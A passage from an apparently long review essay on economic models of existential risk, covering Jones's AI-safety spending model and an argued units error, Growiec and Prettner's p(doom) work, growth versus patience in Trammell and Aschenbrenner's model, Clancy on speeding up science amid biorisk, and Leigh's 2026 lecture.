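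On that path, cutting the hazard rate by a tenth for the next hundred years would raise the chance of long-term survival by about one percentage point. If humanity then faced only a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, that increase would be worth about 80 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in Thorstad's simple model. The new model therefore shows that risk can be high today and reducing it can still be enormously valuable, but not that this is likely, which depends on β, γ and how governments behave.

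### Jones on how much to spend on AI safety

In the March 2025 paper, Jones asks how much people should spend to reduce existential risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. They live through a decade in which they can give up part of their income for safety. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The best level of spending satisfies

spending / consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

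Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. As a first guess, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180 years of consumption, which gives 1.8%. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 by limiting their activity during a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%.

The full model gives larger numbers. The table shows how the best share of GDP to spend each year changes with the assumptions.

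| Assumption | Spending | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, initial risk of 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also solved the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the cases, mostly because the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

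These shares appear to be too high because of a mistake in units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, using Jones's figure of $85,000 in GDP per person. That spending would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of consumption, so it overvalues life by a factor of ten relative to spending.

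The correction is simple because only the product of the initial risk and the value of life affects the solution. The published 15.8% is correct for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. Selfish people should spend nothing at a risk of 1%, because spending is worthwhile for them only when the risk is above about 2.4%. People who also care about a future generation, as in the last row of the table, should spend about 5% of GDP even at a risk of 1%.

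This also removes an apparent conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Their planner faces a risk of about 1% per decade in year 75, values the future at 210 years of consumption and gives up nothing for safety. The conclusion that people should spend a lot on AI safety can still hold, but only if the risk is higher or people care more about future generations. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these estimates were not limited to a single decade.

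Technology plays no part in Jones's policy response. Income and the initial risk are fixed, and people choose their spending once. The table shows that if the risk doubles and people get no richer, they spend more, but the remaining risk still rises by about 80%, from 0.67% to 1.20%. The wealth argument holds only if technology raises incomes as well as danger and most of the danger can be removed, but Jones's main case assumes that half of it cannot be removed.

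Some readers took the high spending figures as settled. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarized the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, or more than a thousandfold. A commenter asked how much each dollar was supposed to reduce the risk, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could make things worse because many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. Jones's model can't be used to assess that concern because it assumes that spending never raises the risk.

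### Growiec and Prettner on AI and consumption

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare whole futures instead of choosing a level of spending. They ask how much existential risk a planner would accept for the rapid growth that might follow an AI takeover, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. Their planner would pay a lot even when the risk is low. If the risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer never to develop such AI. Faster growth can outweigh the danger only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

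In one of their scenarios, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard rate. They expect fully automated economies could grow by 20–30% a year. At 30% growth, the hazard rate would climb 15 times as fast as at 2%.

Unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the scenario has no policy variable, so growth only makes people less safe. It shows what unregulated growth could do, but not whether a richer society would regulate more strictly. Growiec and Prettner conclude from their comparisons that the world invests far too little in AI safety, a judgment that also depends on how much the investment would achieve.

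### Growth against patience

People who want more protection for the future can try to make society richer or make it care more about later generations. *‘Existential Risk and Growth’ Deep Dive #1* notes that Aschenbrenner compared the two approaches in the 2020 version. With the 2024 equations, we can work out exactly when they are equally effective.

Late on the planner's path with γ above 1, the value of civilization is close to its upper limit, 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). As before, multiplying technology by m then multiplies the hazard rate by

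m^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

Dividing the discount rate by m instead multiplies the value of civilization by m, and the hazard rate by

m^(−β/(β+γ−1))

The two effects are equal when (β − α)(γ − 1) = β, or

γ = 2 + α/(β − α)

Since α is above zero and β is greater than α, this value of γ is always above 2. For any lower γ, dividing the discount rate by some factor reduces the long-run hazard rate more than multiplying technology by the same factor. The table shows, for α = 1, how many doublings of technology reduce the long-run hazard rate as much as halving the discount rate.

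| γ | β = 2 | β = 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the simulation's parameters, halving the discount rate is worth four doublings of technology, or about 140 years of growth at 2%.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling technology cuts the policy variable x by 34%, and halving the discount rate cuts it by 24%. Greater patience lowers the hazard rate much more than better technology does, because better technology also creates new danger. Their statement in the 2024 version that the two changes affect policy and the probability of survival "similarly" is therefore roughly true of policy but not of the hazard rate.

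In *Securing posterity*, a 2020 essay for general readers in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner calculated that doubling consumption might reduce existential risk as much as lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. In the 2024 simulation, doubling technology reduces risk only as much as lowering the rate to about 1.7%. Growth may still be more practical, since it doesn't require changing people's values. This comparison also leaves out that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

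Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the risk of human extinction always adds to people's discount rate, making them less patient. The risk of their own death can do the same, but having children can partly or fully offset that effect. The paper concludes that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it.

How the level of risk affects the value of prevention depends on how we measure prevention. With a discount rate ρ and a constant hazard rate δ, a steady stream of welfare has a present value of 1/(ρ + δ) years of welfare. If ρ is 2%, that is about 48 years at a hazard rate of 0.1% and 25 years at a hazard rate of 2%. Lowering the hazard rate by 0.1 percentage points for a year is therefore worth about half as much at the higher rate. But lowering it by a tenth is worth about ten times as much at the higher rate, because a tenth of 2% is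 20 times a tenth of 0.1%. Thorstad's simple model has no discounting, so the value of a one-tenth cut is the same at every level of risk.

### Clancy on whether to speed up science

Clancy asks whether a philanthropist who makes scientific institutions more effective does good on balance. In Clancy's preferred estimate, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy weighs this benefit against the danger that advances in biology will soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. Faster science brings these advances sooner. Clancy calls the period that follows them the "time of perils", a narrower use of the phrase than Thorstad's.

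If the new dangers would not end civilization, science is worth speeding up as long as they cause extra deaths each year of less than about 0.15% of the population, or some 12 million people today. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament, even those of the subject experts, are well below this level.

The possibility of extinction makes it much less certain whether science should be sped up. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, it is better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. The superforecasters put the yearly extinction risk 140 times lower, which by simple proportion raises that threshold to around 14,000 years. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, which lies between the two thresholds. Someone who assumes that hazard should therefore slow science down if the experts are right and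 speed it up if the superforecasters are. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecasts.

Someone who expects the hazard to fall nearly to zero may value the future at far more than 14,000 years. That seems to make the case against faster science overwhelming, but the case also depends on what lowers the hazard. Clancy's baseline model includes no policy that tightens as the danger grows. Later in the report, Clancy considers whether science itself could eventually end the dangerous period, in which case it may be better to get through that period quickly.

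Suppose the new viruses become possible in 15 years and protection arrives 25 years later. If science produces both, doubling its speed shortens the exposure from 25 years to 12.5. If the protection comes from AI that develops on its own schedule, doubling the speed of biology lengthens the exposure to 32.5 years. Clancy takes the second possibility seriously because AI companies work largely outside the academic institutions that the philanthropist would help.

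The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that nobody can separate useful research from harmful research for more than a few years. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

### How the models enter public debate

Public arguments often claim more than the models support. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work as a case for speeding up AI, which its full title calls "the solution to AI risk". But their results do not cover speeding up AI alone while laws and safety research stay on their original schedules.

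Andrew Leigh drew more cautious conclusions in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture he gave at the University of Tasmania that May and the Australian Treasury published. Leigh argues that markets reward dangerous capability much more than defensive capacity. Governments also neglect defensive capacity, because other countries share the benefits, future people cannot vote and preventing a disaster earns no credit.

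Leigh cites several of the models in support, sometimes loosely. According to the lecture, Jones's baseline calls for spending above 8% of GDP. The baseline figure is 15.8%, and 8.1% is the average over the random simulations. Leigh also reports that in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2026 version, safety depends on how governments shape the mix of growth. That is closer to Leigh's own view. The abstract of the December 2025 version is about the overall growth rate, not the mix of technologies.

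Leigh proposes that governments ask how each new technology would change the hazard rate. This question is useful for a tool for engineering viruses, which governments might delay without slowing anything else. For broader technologies, the immediate effect can be misleading. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, and a technology would double it for ten years and then cut it to half its original level. The technology would raise risk for the first decade but lower cumulative risk over fifty years from about 5% to about 4%.
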